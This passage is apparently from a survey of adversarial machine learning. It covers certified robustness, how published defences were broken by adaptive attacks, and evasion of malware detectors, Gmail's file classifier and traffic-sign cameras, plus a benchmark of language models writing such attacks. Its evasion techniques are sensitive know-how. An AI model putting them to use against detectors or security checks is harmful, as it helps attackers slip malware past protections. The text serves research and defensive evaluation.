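Higher resolution does not increase the change per pixel that the guarantee covers. Cohen's team showed that doubling a picture's width and height allows twice the noise and therefore twice the radius, because a classifier can average neighbouring pixels. But the square root of the number of values also doubles, which cancels the gain.

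### What the votes cost

The number of noisy copies limits the radius, even if the classifier puts all of them in the same class. With n unanimous copies and 99.9% confidence, the highest p that anyone can prove is 0.001^(1/n):

| Noisy copies, all in one class | Highest provable p | Largest R at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
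| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Going from 100,000 copies to a million takes ten times as much computing and adds only 0.26 to the radius. The results from Cohen and colleagues show this limit. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, their ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 29% at a radius of 1.5 and zero at 2.0. Doubling the noise raised certified accuracy at 2.0 to 19%, but clean accuracy fell from 57% to 44% because the noise also obscures the image.

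Certifying one picture on a graphics card of the time took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. A product could skip the certificate and classify by a vote over only 100 copies of the picture, which took 0.15 seconds for ImageNet. With so few copies, the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures, and an attacker can raise that share by altering pictures to split the vote.

*RRISE* (2026) replaces the thousands of runs per picture with one run of a second network trained to predict the outcome of the vote. A calibration step lowers the prediction to guard against overestimates. Such calibration normally assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration data, but an attacker can choose inputs that do not.

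### Certified accuracy since 2019

Smoothing made certificates possible on full-size photographs, but it needed a classifier that could cope with heavy noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) met this need by combining two existing models, neither of which they trained for the ImageNet results. A diffusion model, built to generate pictures, removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier then identifies the cleaned picture. A single denoising step gave more accurate answers than the usual hundreds of steps, probably because the later steps add fresh noise and destroy information about the original.

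The table gives certified accuracy in percent at several ℓ2 radii. Researchers usually report the accuracy from the best noise level for each radius, so one row may combine several models.

| Method | ImageNet, R = 0.5 | R = 1 | R = 2 | R = 3 | CIFAR-10, R = 0.25 | R = 0.5 | R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 | 61 | 43 | 22 |
| Best others before diffusion denoisers | 57.0 | 44.6 | 30.4 | 23.4 | 74.9 | 63.4 | 39.8 |
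| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 35.5 |

Denoising helped most at small radii and fell behind at large ones. (The CIFAR-10 figures in the last row come from a version that the team fine-tuned.) Denoising also preserved more clean accuracy, with 82.8% for the ImageNet model in the first column against 67% for Cohen's. But it took more compute to run. At the team's reported speed of 1.5 seconds per image, the 10,000 noisy copies needed for one ImageNet certificate would take over four hours on a single data-centre chip. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still used this method as its ImageNet baseline, with the same classifier and diffusion model.

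Another line of work gives certificates that need no sampling. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of K, moving the input by a distance d changes the score by at most K × d. When the score is 0.8 away from the decision boundary, no input change smaller than 0.8/K can alter the decision. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound on K, but this bound is usually far too high. For ten layers that could each double a distance, it is 1,024, even if the network never stretches any distance that much. Layers that use orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching any distance, so each has a constant of exactly 1.

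Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this design to two billion weights. Their largest model has a certified accuracy of 22.4% on ImageNet at radius 1, up from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. Diffusion denoising was already well ahead in 2022, with 54.3% at the same radius. On CIFAR-10 with synthetic training pictures, a smaller version of LipNeXt reaches 68.6% at a radius of 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42, compared with 67.4% and 54.5% for the strongest rival in their comparison, from 2025. The advantage of the Lipschitz design is that it provides a certificate from a single run of the model, with no chance of error from an unlucky random sample. But it greatly reduces clean accuracy, and the ImageNet model at radius 1 classifies only 41% of unaltered pictures correctly.

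At the bounds that researchers use for adversarial training, all of these methods certify far lower accuracy than the best robust models keep under attack. On CIFAR-10, a certificate must have an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to cover every change allowed by an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. Cohen's smoothed classifiers had a certified accuracy of only 14% at a radius of 1.5. The five-layer interval network reaches 32.24%, less than half of the 73.71% that the best adversarially trained network keeps under attack. On ImageNet, the usual bound of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table, while robust models average 46.69% under attack at that bound.

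Loose proofs explain only part of this shortfall. For the interval network, the accuracy guaranteed by proof is within half a point of the accuracy measured under attack, so nearly all of its shortfall comes from the restrictions that made its robustness provable.

### Attackers outside the ball

A certificate covers only inputs within a radius R of a picture, and attackers have no reason to stay within that radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that rotating or shifting a picture changes many pixel values by large amounts, though a person still sees the same object. They add that current radii are often too small to cover even changes that nobody would notice.

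Their second objection is that a certificate shows only that the decision is stable, not that it is correct. A useless classifier that puts every input in the same class three times out of four gets a certificate for every picture, with a radius of 0.34 at σ = 0.5. Adversarial inputs can get certificates too. If the attacker has moved a picture by less than the certified radius, the model would have given the unaltered picture the same class, so the attack made no difference. If he has moved it further, the certificate may cover a wrong answer that the attack caused. The defender sees only the picture that arrives and cannot tell which has happened. An attacker who can see the radius also learns how far he has to move the picture, so the researchers recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

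Defenders of certificates can reply that resistance to small changes is necessary for security, even if it is not sufficient. An attacker who can rotate or repaint a picture can also make tiny changes to it, so a model that fails against tiny changes fails against that attacker too. Cullen and his co-authors accept that certificates are a partial improvement, but they worry that the word "guarantee" will persuade buyers to drop other protections.

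The reply is sound for photographs that people upload as files, but it fails where the attacker cannot make small changes to every feature. Most points in the ball around a malware file are programs that would no longer run, so a detector could misclassify them without being any less safe. Certificates for malware detectors therefore need other bounds, such as a limit on how many bytes the attacker edits.

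Cullen's team says certification research is still at a low level of technology readiness, and calls for shared, audited code and for tests on the data real users have.

### Where the software departs from the proof

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. A standard 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits. A proof may show that a score stays above zero by 0.00000001, while the deployed program, which rounds after each of thousands of additions, returns a negative score. An attacker can search for inputs where the rounding errors add up to change the decision. Different chips may also add the numbers in a different order, so a certificate calculated on one machine can be false on another. A careful verifier rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up, and also allows for rounding in the deployed model. Cullen and colleagues cite a precedent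 from differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding noise to published statistics. Researchers there exploited floating-point arithmetic to attack systems that were private in theory.

Small errors can build up across the layers of a Lipschitz network. Hu and colleagues update their orthogonal matrices with a shortcut that leaves the matrices slightly inexact, so after each pass through the training data they replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. If 32 layers each stretched distances by one part in a thousand, K would be about 1.03 instead of 1, and every certified radius would be 3% too large.

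Mistakes in a smoothing program can also produce invalid certificates. The program must estimate p from fresh noisy copies, because reusing the ones that selected the candidate class would bias the estimate upwards. The diffusion models that Carlini and colleagues used expect brightness values from −1 to 1, while other researchers measure radii on a scale from 0 to 1, so the team had to halve each radius. Without this step, the program would run normally but report certified radii twice as large as the proof allows.

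## How published defences were broken

Most published defences have no certificate of robustness. Their inventors attack the defended model themselves and report the accuracy that remains. Later attacks have often cut that accuracy by tens of percentage points. The most common reason is gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient that attacks follow but does not remove the adversarial inputs.

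### A slope of zero

A toy model computes a score of 10x from one number, x, and outputs "yes" if the score exceeds 2.5. An attacker starts at x = 0.27 and may change x by up to 0.03. The slope of the score is 10, so lowering x lowers the score. At x = 0.24 the score is 2.4 and the output is "no".

The defender now rounds x to one decimal before the model receives it. At 0.27 the model receives 0.3, scores 3 and answers "yes". The same happens at 0.26 and 0.28, so the slope at 0.27 is zero. PGD therefore leaves x unchanged, and a tester who relied on it might report that the defence had worked.

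But 0.24 still flips the answer, because it rounds to 0.2 and scores only 2. The rounding leaves the boundary between "yes" and "no" at 0.25, so the attacker just needs another way to find the direction. He runs the model with the rounding to get its answer, but leaves the rounding out when he computes the slope. The slope is then 10 again, and he steps down to 0.24.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used this method against real defences. They replaced any operation that had no useful slope with a smooth stand-in, but only when computing slopes. The stand-in makes each direction slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. When they also used it to run the model, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

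Very large scores can also reduce the slope of the loss to zero. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score. If the correct class leads by 200, every other class gets a probability below 10⁻⁸⁶, which is too small for a 32-bit number to hold. The computer rounds it to zero, and the slope becomes zero. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand has this effect without changing any of the classifier's decisions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 defence on which almost every slope was zero for this reason. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work again.

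### The record since 2016

Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a second network to reproduce the class probabilities of a first one. The second network ends up with very large scores, which hide its gradients. *Auto-ART* recounts that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated this defence with an attack that treats the search for a small change to the input as an optimisation problem. Their attack follows the raw scores instead of the probabilities.

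Other researchers tried to detect and reject altered pictures instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers and found that an attacker who knew the detector could evade every one. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was there.

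Athalye and his co-authors then examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attackers without offering a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two, adversarial training and a close variant of it, held up.

By 2020 nearly every paper on a new defence reported an adaptive attack, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To find out whether this had solved the problem, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, chosen to cover a range of strategies. They reduced the accuracy of all thirteen substantially below what had been claimed. The developers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did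 not reply.

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that classifies a picture at several resolutions at once and needs no adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. Researchers have since used adaptive attacks to break twelve defences for language models.

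The table compares how some of these defences performed in their inventors' tests and in the re-evaluations. In each row, the attacker may change every value by up to about 8/255.

| Defence | What it does | Pictures | Accuracy claimed | After an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
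| PixelDefend | Redraws the picture with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | Combines several resolutions and layers | CIFAR-10 | 72% (62% with the released code) | 11% |

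*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them.

### How the hidden slopes came to light

Thermometer encoding works like the rounding in the toy example. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a small change in brightness changes the code only if it crosses into another level. Its inventors designed an attack for pictures encoded this way and trained a network against it. But the attack was weak, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks. Under Athalye and colleagues' stronger attack, its accuracy fell to 30%, lower than the 47% that adversarial training kept without the encoding.

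The inventors' own results contained a warning. Adversarial pictures made for a different model cut accuracy to 67%, whereas the white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker who knows the weights can do anything that an outsider can, so if he does worse, his attack has failed to find something. Athalye's team lists other signs of masking:

- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
- Random guessing within the bound finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack misses.
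- A larger bound does not help the attacker.
- Some pictures survive even when the attacker may change them without limit. He could then replace a cat with a dog, so no classifier should survive this test.

The k-winners-take-all defence was designed to hide the slopes. It sets all but the largest outputs of each layer to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can switch on a different set of neurons and make the scores jump. The slope at one point is therefore a poor guide to the scores a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the slopes at 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture, and reduced accuracy almost to zero.

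Slopes can also vanish in very long calculations. PixelDefend redraws a picture in a long series of steps before classifying it, and its inventors dismissed an attack on the whole process as impractical. Athalye's team ignored the redrawing when computing the slope, as in the toy example. The same approach only partly defeated Defense-GAN, a related defence for handwritten digits, succeeding 45% of the time. However, the team showed that even a perfect version of Defense-GAN would let some adversarial digits through unchanged.

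### Defences that rely on chance

If a model drops neurons or shifts the picture at random, the slope differs from one run to the next, so a direction computed from one run may be useless on the next. Attackers can get around this with a method called expectation over transformation, in which they compute the slope many times with fresh randomness and follow the average.

Stochastic activation pruning, which switches off neurons at random, looked robust because it was tested with an attack that took a single step along a single slope. An attack that averaged ten slopes at each step reduced its accuracy to zero. Random resizing was tested with a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and the paper that proposed it called an attack on a larger set "computationally impossible". But an attacker can sample the combinations at random at each step instead of trying them all. This reduced accuracy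 from 32.8% to zero, even when the attack counted as a success only if the model was wrong in all ten trials.

Unlike randomised smoothing, these defences come with no proof of robustness, and one that draws random numbers only once or a few times may be unreliable. One of the thirteen defences from 2020 misclassified unaltered digits 5–10% of the time because its scores varied so much between runs. An attacker could resubmit the same picture until the model made a mistake, and at a 5% error rate, fourteen attempts would give a better than even chance of success.

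A more recent example is diffusion purification, which adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model that is meant to remove both the noise and any alteration. *Auto-ART* cites work from 2025 in which the defence's robustness collapsed once the testers computed the slopes correctly and drew enough random samples. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies did not prevent this.

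### Fooling the detector as well

Two of the ten detectors from 2017 are networks trained to recognise adversarial pictures. On handwritten digits they caught 98% or more of the attacks by someone who did not know about them. Carlini and Wagner then attacked each detector together with its classifier. One of the detectors is a separate network, so they treated the pair as a single classifier with one additional class, "adversarial", whose score is

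(detector's score + 1) × (highest ordinary class score)

If the highest class score is 5 and the detector's score is 0.2, the additional class scores 6 and the combined model chooses it. If the detector's score is −0.2, the additional class scores 4 and the model chooses the ordinary class. An attack that makes the model choose a wrong ordinary class has therefore fooled both networks. The attack succeeded every time, and it had to change the picture only about 10% more than without the detector, or less than 5% more on CIFAR-10.

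"The Odds are Odd" proposed a detector that adds noise to a picture and rejects the picture if the class scores shift too much, on the assumption that all adversarial pictures show such shifts. Pictures made by common attacks do show them. PGD produces pictures about which the model is unusually confident, while attacks that seek the smallest change stop close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the model's answer.

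Tramèr's team altered the attacked picture until the model gave it the same scores as an ordinary picture of another class. This left the detector little to detect, and its detection rate fell from the 71.4% its inventors had reported to 17%. When the team also averaged over the detector's noise, the detector caught no adversarial pictures, though it still rejected some harmless ones.

### AutoAttack and its blind spots

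Many of the inventors had run weak tests with too few steps, no restarts or an attack borrowed from a paper on another defence. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that nobody would have to choose these settings. Its four attacks work as follows:

- Auto-PGD on the usual loss is PGD with a step size that adjusts itself. It starts with steps of twice ε. At fixed checkpoints it halves them if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if it has stopped making progress, and then continues from the best picture so far.
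- Auto-PGD on a rescaled loss divides the correct class's lead over the runner-up by its lead over the class in third place. Scores of 9, 6 and 3 give 3/6 = 0.5, and so do scores of 9,000, 6,000 and 3,000, so large scores cannot hide the slope. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, instead of the highest loss within the bound.
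- Square Attack changes the picture at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no slopes at all, only up to 5,000 queries.

A picture counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks. Using several matters because any one of them can fail badly. Against one defence from 2020, Auto-PGD with the usual loss left accuracy at 89.48%, while Auto-PGD with the rescaled loss reduced it to zero.

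Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models whose output does not depend on chance. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. For the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 percentage points of one from a test that required much more computation. Croce and Hein nevertheless described AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not the strongest possible attack.

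A fixed test has settings that suit most models, and a new defence may be the exception. RobustBench therefore lists the best known figure next to AutoAttack's. For k-winners-take-all, AutoAttack gives 18.50%, nearly all of it due to Square Attack, since the gradient attacks left more than 30%. Thirty restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD lowered the figure to 7.40%. (The 0.16% in the table above is for a different network with the same defence.)

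Two other entries add a component to a network that is already robust. One adds a neural ODE, a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The original network scores 66.56% on the leaderboard, and the version with the block scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adversarial pictures made for the original network reduced that to 64.20%. The other entry, MeanSparse, takes internal values that are close to their average and sets them to exactly that average, which hides slopes just as rounding does. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for its original network. A stronger attack that replaced this step with a smooth approximation cut the score to 73.10%, which put MeanSparse behind the 2024 leader. Under these attacks, both additions left the networks slightly less robust than the originals.

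The gap was much larger for "Ensemble everything everywhere". The defence reads a classification from several layers of the network and merges them with a rule that subtracts the highest scores and then takes the third-highest remainder for each class. This rule masks the gradient, and the defence also adds random noise. Zhang's team lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy in stages:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
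|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Pictures made for a version that takes a plain average of the layers | 32.6% |
| Also averaging the slopes over random draws | 27.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

For each picture, the team then chose the better of this attack and one based on Auto-PGD, which gave 10.9%. The attacks used only existing techniques. The team tested only 100 pictures, so each figure could be off by several percentage points, but not by fifty.

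The inventors had offered another argument for their defence. When they altered a blank image until the model answered "cat", the result looked something like a cat. Robust models often behave this way, so the picture seemed to show that the model relied on the same features that people use. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can have readable gradients and still almost no robustness.

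### Rules for a credible test

In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini compared the field with cryptography, which took less than six years to produce AES, a "basically perfect" cipher. After more than six years of work on adversarial inputs, researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. The progress he saw was in knowing how to evaluate a defence.

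Much of that knowledge is in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide by several of the researchers who had broken defences and some who had built them. They ask anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model precise enough for an experiment to disprove the claim of robustness. Attackers must then stay within that threat model. Fooling the defended model with larger changes than the threat model allows may be informative, but it doesn't refute the claim.

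Their guide assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, as cryptographers do with keys, but only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out from queries. Random numbers generated anew for each input meet this condition, but a fixed list of numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can find the list by subtracting the output he expects.

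Inventors should then try as hard as they can to break their own defence. Running standard attacks with standard settings isn't enough, because other researchers tuned those attacks to other defences. Random testing can't replace an attack either. A system that fails on one input in a billion would pass a million random tests 99.9% of the time, but an attacker needs to find only one such input.

Athalye's team also recommends combining the results of different attacks by taking the worst result for each picture before averaging. Suppose that one attack makes a model misclassify 40 of 100 pictures and another makes it misclassify a different 40. Each attack alone leaves the model 60% accurate, but an attacker who can use both reduces its accuracy to 20%.

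The attacks used to test defences can also be flawed. One existing check modifies a defended model so that every picture has an adversarial input nearby, then runs the inventors' attack on it. The attack used for "Ensemble everything everywhere" found only 60% of these inputs, which suggests it was too weak to support any claim. The first version of Zhang's re-evaluation also contained an error. Its attack ran in stages and applied the bound to each stage separately, so the total change to a picture could reach ten times the bound. Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the mistake. For the corrected version, the team saved the altered pictures and checked them with a separate program.

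### What GARD left behind

DARPA's GARD programme began in 2019, and its best-known public products are testing tools. In late 2021 its research teams released Armory, a platform that runs attacks and defences under the same conditions, and an extended version of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences. They also released APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real scenes, and a Google self-study course in which students learn to break defences. Researchers with access to these tools have less excuse for a weak evaluation, but someone still has to design the adaptive attack.

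### Leaving the work to language models

Tramèr's team concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this conclusion with language models that write and run code. It gave them a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and asked them to alter the pictures within the usual bound. An attack succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half its original value.

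Assembling the test showed how hard it is to check published defences. The researchers searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 on defences with public code. After a few hours' work on each, they got 46 to run. The others failed mostly because they needed outdated software or lacked instructions. The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, and the team added 24 simplified defences from the Google course, which students can analyse easily.

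The models worked in four stages: run the defence, compute its gradients, try a one-step attack and extend it to many steps. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on real code, completing these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences respectively. It therefore broke 21% of the real defences, along with 13 of the 24 exercises. Its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 exercises but fewer real defences (the paper gives both six and nine). Scores on the exercises are therefore a poor guide to how well a model can attack defences in researchers' own code.

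Many failures had little to do with how robust the defences were. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. Masked gradients were a more serious obstacle. When the gradients existed but pointed in a useless direction, the models never found the remedy, although Athalye's team had published it seven years earlier. Some of the 51 defences had published attacks that the models might have seen in training, but giving a model the relevant attack paper did not noticeably improve its results.

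These results date from March 2025, and several generations of more capable models have appeared since, so 21% is probably a lower limit on what such systems can do today. Even that rate is useful to an attacker or a tester, because an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, and anyone can verify a success by running the defence on the altered pictures and counting its mistakes.

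## Malware, network and camera classifiers in use

The study of evasion began with spam. In the mid-2000s, Dalvi and colleagues showed that slight edits could get a message past a linear filter, and Lowd and Meek studied "good word" attacks, which add words typical of legitimate mail. By 2007 machine learning and security researchers were holding a joint workshop on evasion. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues trace this history in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) and call it a widespread misconception that the field began in 2014 with image classifiers. Photographs are convenient for research because an attacker can change every pixel freely and anyone can check whether the picture still shows a cat.

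### What an attacker can change

Changing one byte in the wrong place can stop a malicious program from starting. Many of the program's features are also discrete. For example, an Android app either requests access to text messages or it doesn't, so an attacker cannot change that feature by a small amount.

Other features depend on one another. A network connection with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average packet size of 500 bytes. If an attack lowers only the average, to 400, the resulting numbers cannot describe a real connection. The attacker also controls only one end of the connection.

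Malware authors have more freedom in some ways than someone altering a photograph, because the file doesn't have to look the same afterwards. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that criminals already produce large numbers of variants of the same program by compressing or encrypting it. Counting changed bytes helps researchers compare defences, but it doesn't describe a real limit on attackers, whereas the perturbation bound ε roughly does for images.

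### Changing the features or changing the app

An attack on the features produces a list of numbers that would fool the model. To use it, the attacker needs a working file with those features, and usually no formula leads back from the numbers to a file. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call attacks on the real object problem-space attacks. Anyone who designs one has to state four things:

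- which changes the attacker can make automatically
- what the object must still do afterwards
- how it will look plausible to a person who inspects it
- which clean-up steps the changes must survive, such as software that strips out unused code

Changes to a real object also have side effects. Suppose an attacker adds a screen that is common in harmless apps and would by itself lower the malware score by 0.6. The screen needs supporting code, which brings in two more features that raise the score by 0.2 and 0.1. The score therefore falls by only 0.3, and the attacker often cannot calculate this before building the app.

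Pierazzi's team overcame these obstacles by transplanting code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones without changing what the malicious apps did. They attacked DREBIN, a linear detector that checks which components an app contains, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so an attacker must change more features. The attacker knew everything about both detectors. Excluding apps that crashed the team's analysis software, every app they managed to build evaded the detector it was made for, usually after a few minutes of computing. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, but even before any attack it caught only 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (69%), while DREBIN caught 5,330 (90%).

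### Training on disguised malware

Adversarial training is harder with programs than with pictures. Developers can quickly alter the lists of features that represent programs, but the altered lists may describe programs that cannot exist. Or they can alter real files and make sure that these still work, which is slow. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the two approaches on text, botnet traffic and malware in *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2023). The quick feature changes sometimes protected a model as well as realistic changes did, and sometimes helped very little.

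In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas and colleagues (2023) tested ways to train malware detectors that read a program's bytes directly. Adding randomly varied files to the training data did not stop the best attacks. Training on versions of an attack that needed less computation usually helped against the full version, and in the best case cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 5%.

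Nasr and colleagues tried adversarial training on Magika, a model that Gmail uses to recognise file types and send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Training against 10-byte changes lowered Magika's accuracy on unmodified files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it below 90%. Even the smaller loss is serious at Gmail's scale, because it adds 20,000 errors per million files. Once attackers changed more bytes than the model had been trained against, their success rate quickly rose to nearly 100%. The team did not pursue the method further.

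### Scores that additions cannot lower

The easiest way to disguise a malicious program is to add content to it, because additions are less likely than deletions to break it. A monotonic classifier is designed so that added content can never lower the malware score. Its developers choose features that additions can't decrease, such as counts, and forbid negative weights.

The toy detector from the beginning had weights 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5 and a threshold of 0.8. Suppose its second feature counts phrases common in harmless software. The malware with features 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4 scores 1.1, and the detector blocks it. If the attacker pastes in more phrases and raises the second feature to 0.7, the score drops to 1.2 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the file gets through. A monotonic version with weights 2.0, 0 and 0.5 gives the file a score of 1.4 before and after the change.

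However, the monotonic detector can block harmless files that the original lets through. For example, a backup program that encrypts disks might have the features 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. The original detector gives it a score of 1.0 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.2 and lets it through, but the monotonic one gives it 1.1 and blocks it. Raising the monotonic detector's threshold to 1.2 would remove this false alarm, but it would also let through malware with the features 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, which scores 1.15. The original detector catches that malware with a score of 1.05. Because the monotonic detector no longer uses evidence that a file is harmless, it must either raise more false alarms or miss more malware.

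Incer and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, tested a monotonic classifier on more than a million programs. It caught 62% of newer malware with false alarms on 1% of harmless files, a drop in detection of about 13% compared with an unrestricted classifier. Microsoft wrote in 2019 that its Defender antivirus had used monotonic models since the previous year. Defender runs them alongside ordinary models, so it doesn't have to rely on the weaker monotonic models alone.

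The guarantee covers only added content. Attackers who encrypt or compress the original content replace it, which may remove the features that led to its detection.

### Certificates for files

*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) certifies a malware detector's decision by cutting a file into segments, classifying each one separately and taking a majority vote. Suppose a file has 20 segments of 100,000 bytes, and 15 are classified as malicious. An attacker who overwrites one continuous run of 300,000 bytes can alter at most four segments. Whatever the attacker writes there, at least 11 of the 20 segments will still be classified as malicious, so the majority decision will not change.

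This certificate covers large changes only if they are in one place and don't change the file's length. Inserting a single byte near the start shifts everything after it and can alter every segment. Long additions at the end create new segments, which add votes.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) also covers insertions and deletions. It is a form of randomised smoothing that deletes bytes at random instead of adding noise. On a detector that reads raw bytes, it reached a certified accuracy of 91% for up to 128 inserted, deleted or replaced bytes. That is far more than the few bytes that fooled Magika, but an attacker can easily add thousands of bytes to a program. Like other smoothed classifiers, it also has to run the model many times on each file.

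### Tests on antivirus software and Gmail

In July 2019 researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company, bypassed the antivirus model sold by Cylance. They found that the model was strongly biased towards text from one video game, and that adding such text to malware could make it look harmless. In their account, carried by the AI Incident Database, they reported success with all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a sample of 384. Cylance's own tests put the rate at 50%, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The center judged that, at either rate, the bypass took little enough effort for unsophisticated attackers to use.

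Within days, Cylance released a patch that removed the most easily manipulated features and added checks for tampering. The CERT Coordination Center expected no easy solution, because the remaining features could almost certainly still be manipulated. It advised customers to keep other layers of detection.

In the public 2019 Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition, contestants received 50 malicious files and three detectors whose workings they could inspect. One detector was a monotonic neural network, built with no negative weights. The winner, William Fleshman, had helped invent the monotonic network. He evaded all three detectors with all 50 files.

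Nasr's team tested Gmail in 2025 with Google's permission and the help of its engineers, which was unusual. Google had published its file-type classifier, Magika, and used the same weights in production, so every attacker had white-box access. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify a file's type 90% of the time while the file kept working. The team also sent a malicious document through Gmail to its own account, but this worked only under certain conditions because the file had to pass several other checks.

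Retraining the model and keeping the new weights secret was not enough to stop attacks. Attacks that changed 10 bytes and were developed on one substitute model worked on the retrained version only 35% of the time, but attackers who trained more substitutes did much better. Google now scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, which adds less than a microsecond per file. A well-resourced attacker then has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. But the researchers accept that someone with the weights and the key could still break this defence, so it depends on protection against theft.

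### Traffic signs on the road

Cars with driver assistance use cameras to read traffic signs, and several research teams have fooled sign-recognition models with stickers and posters. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks that hide a sign from a camera would work against four car models from leading brands. They had no access to the cars' software, so they developed stickers on public AI models and tested them on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

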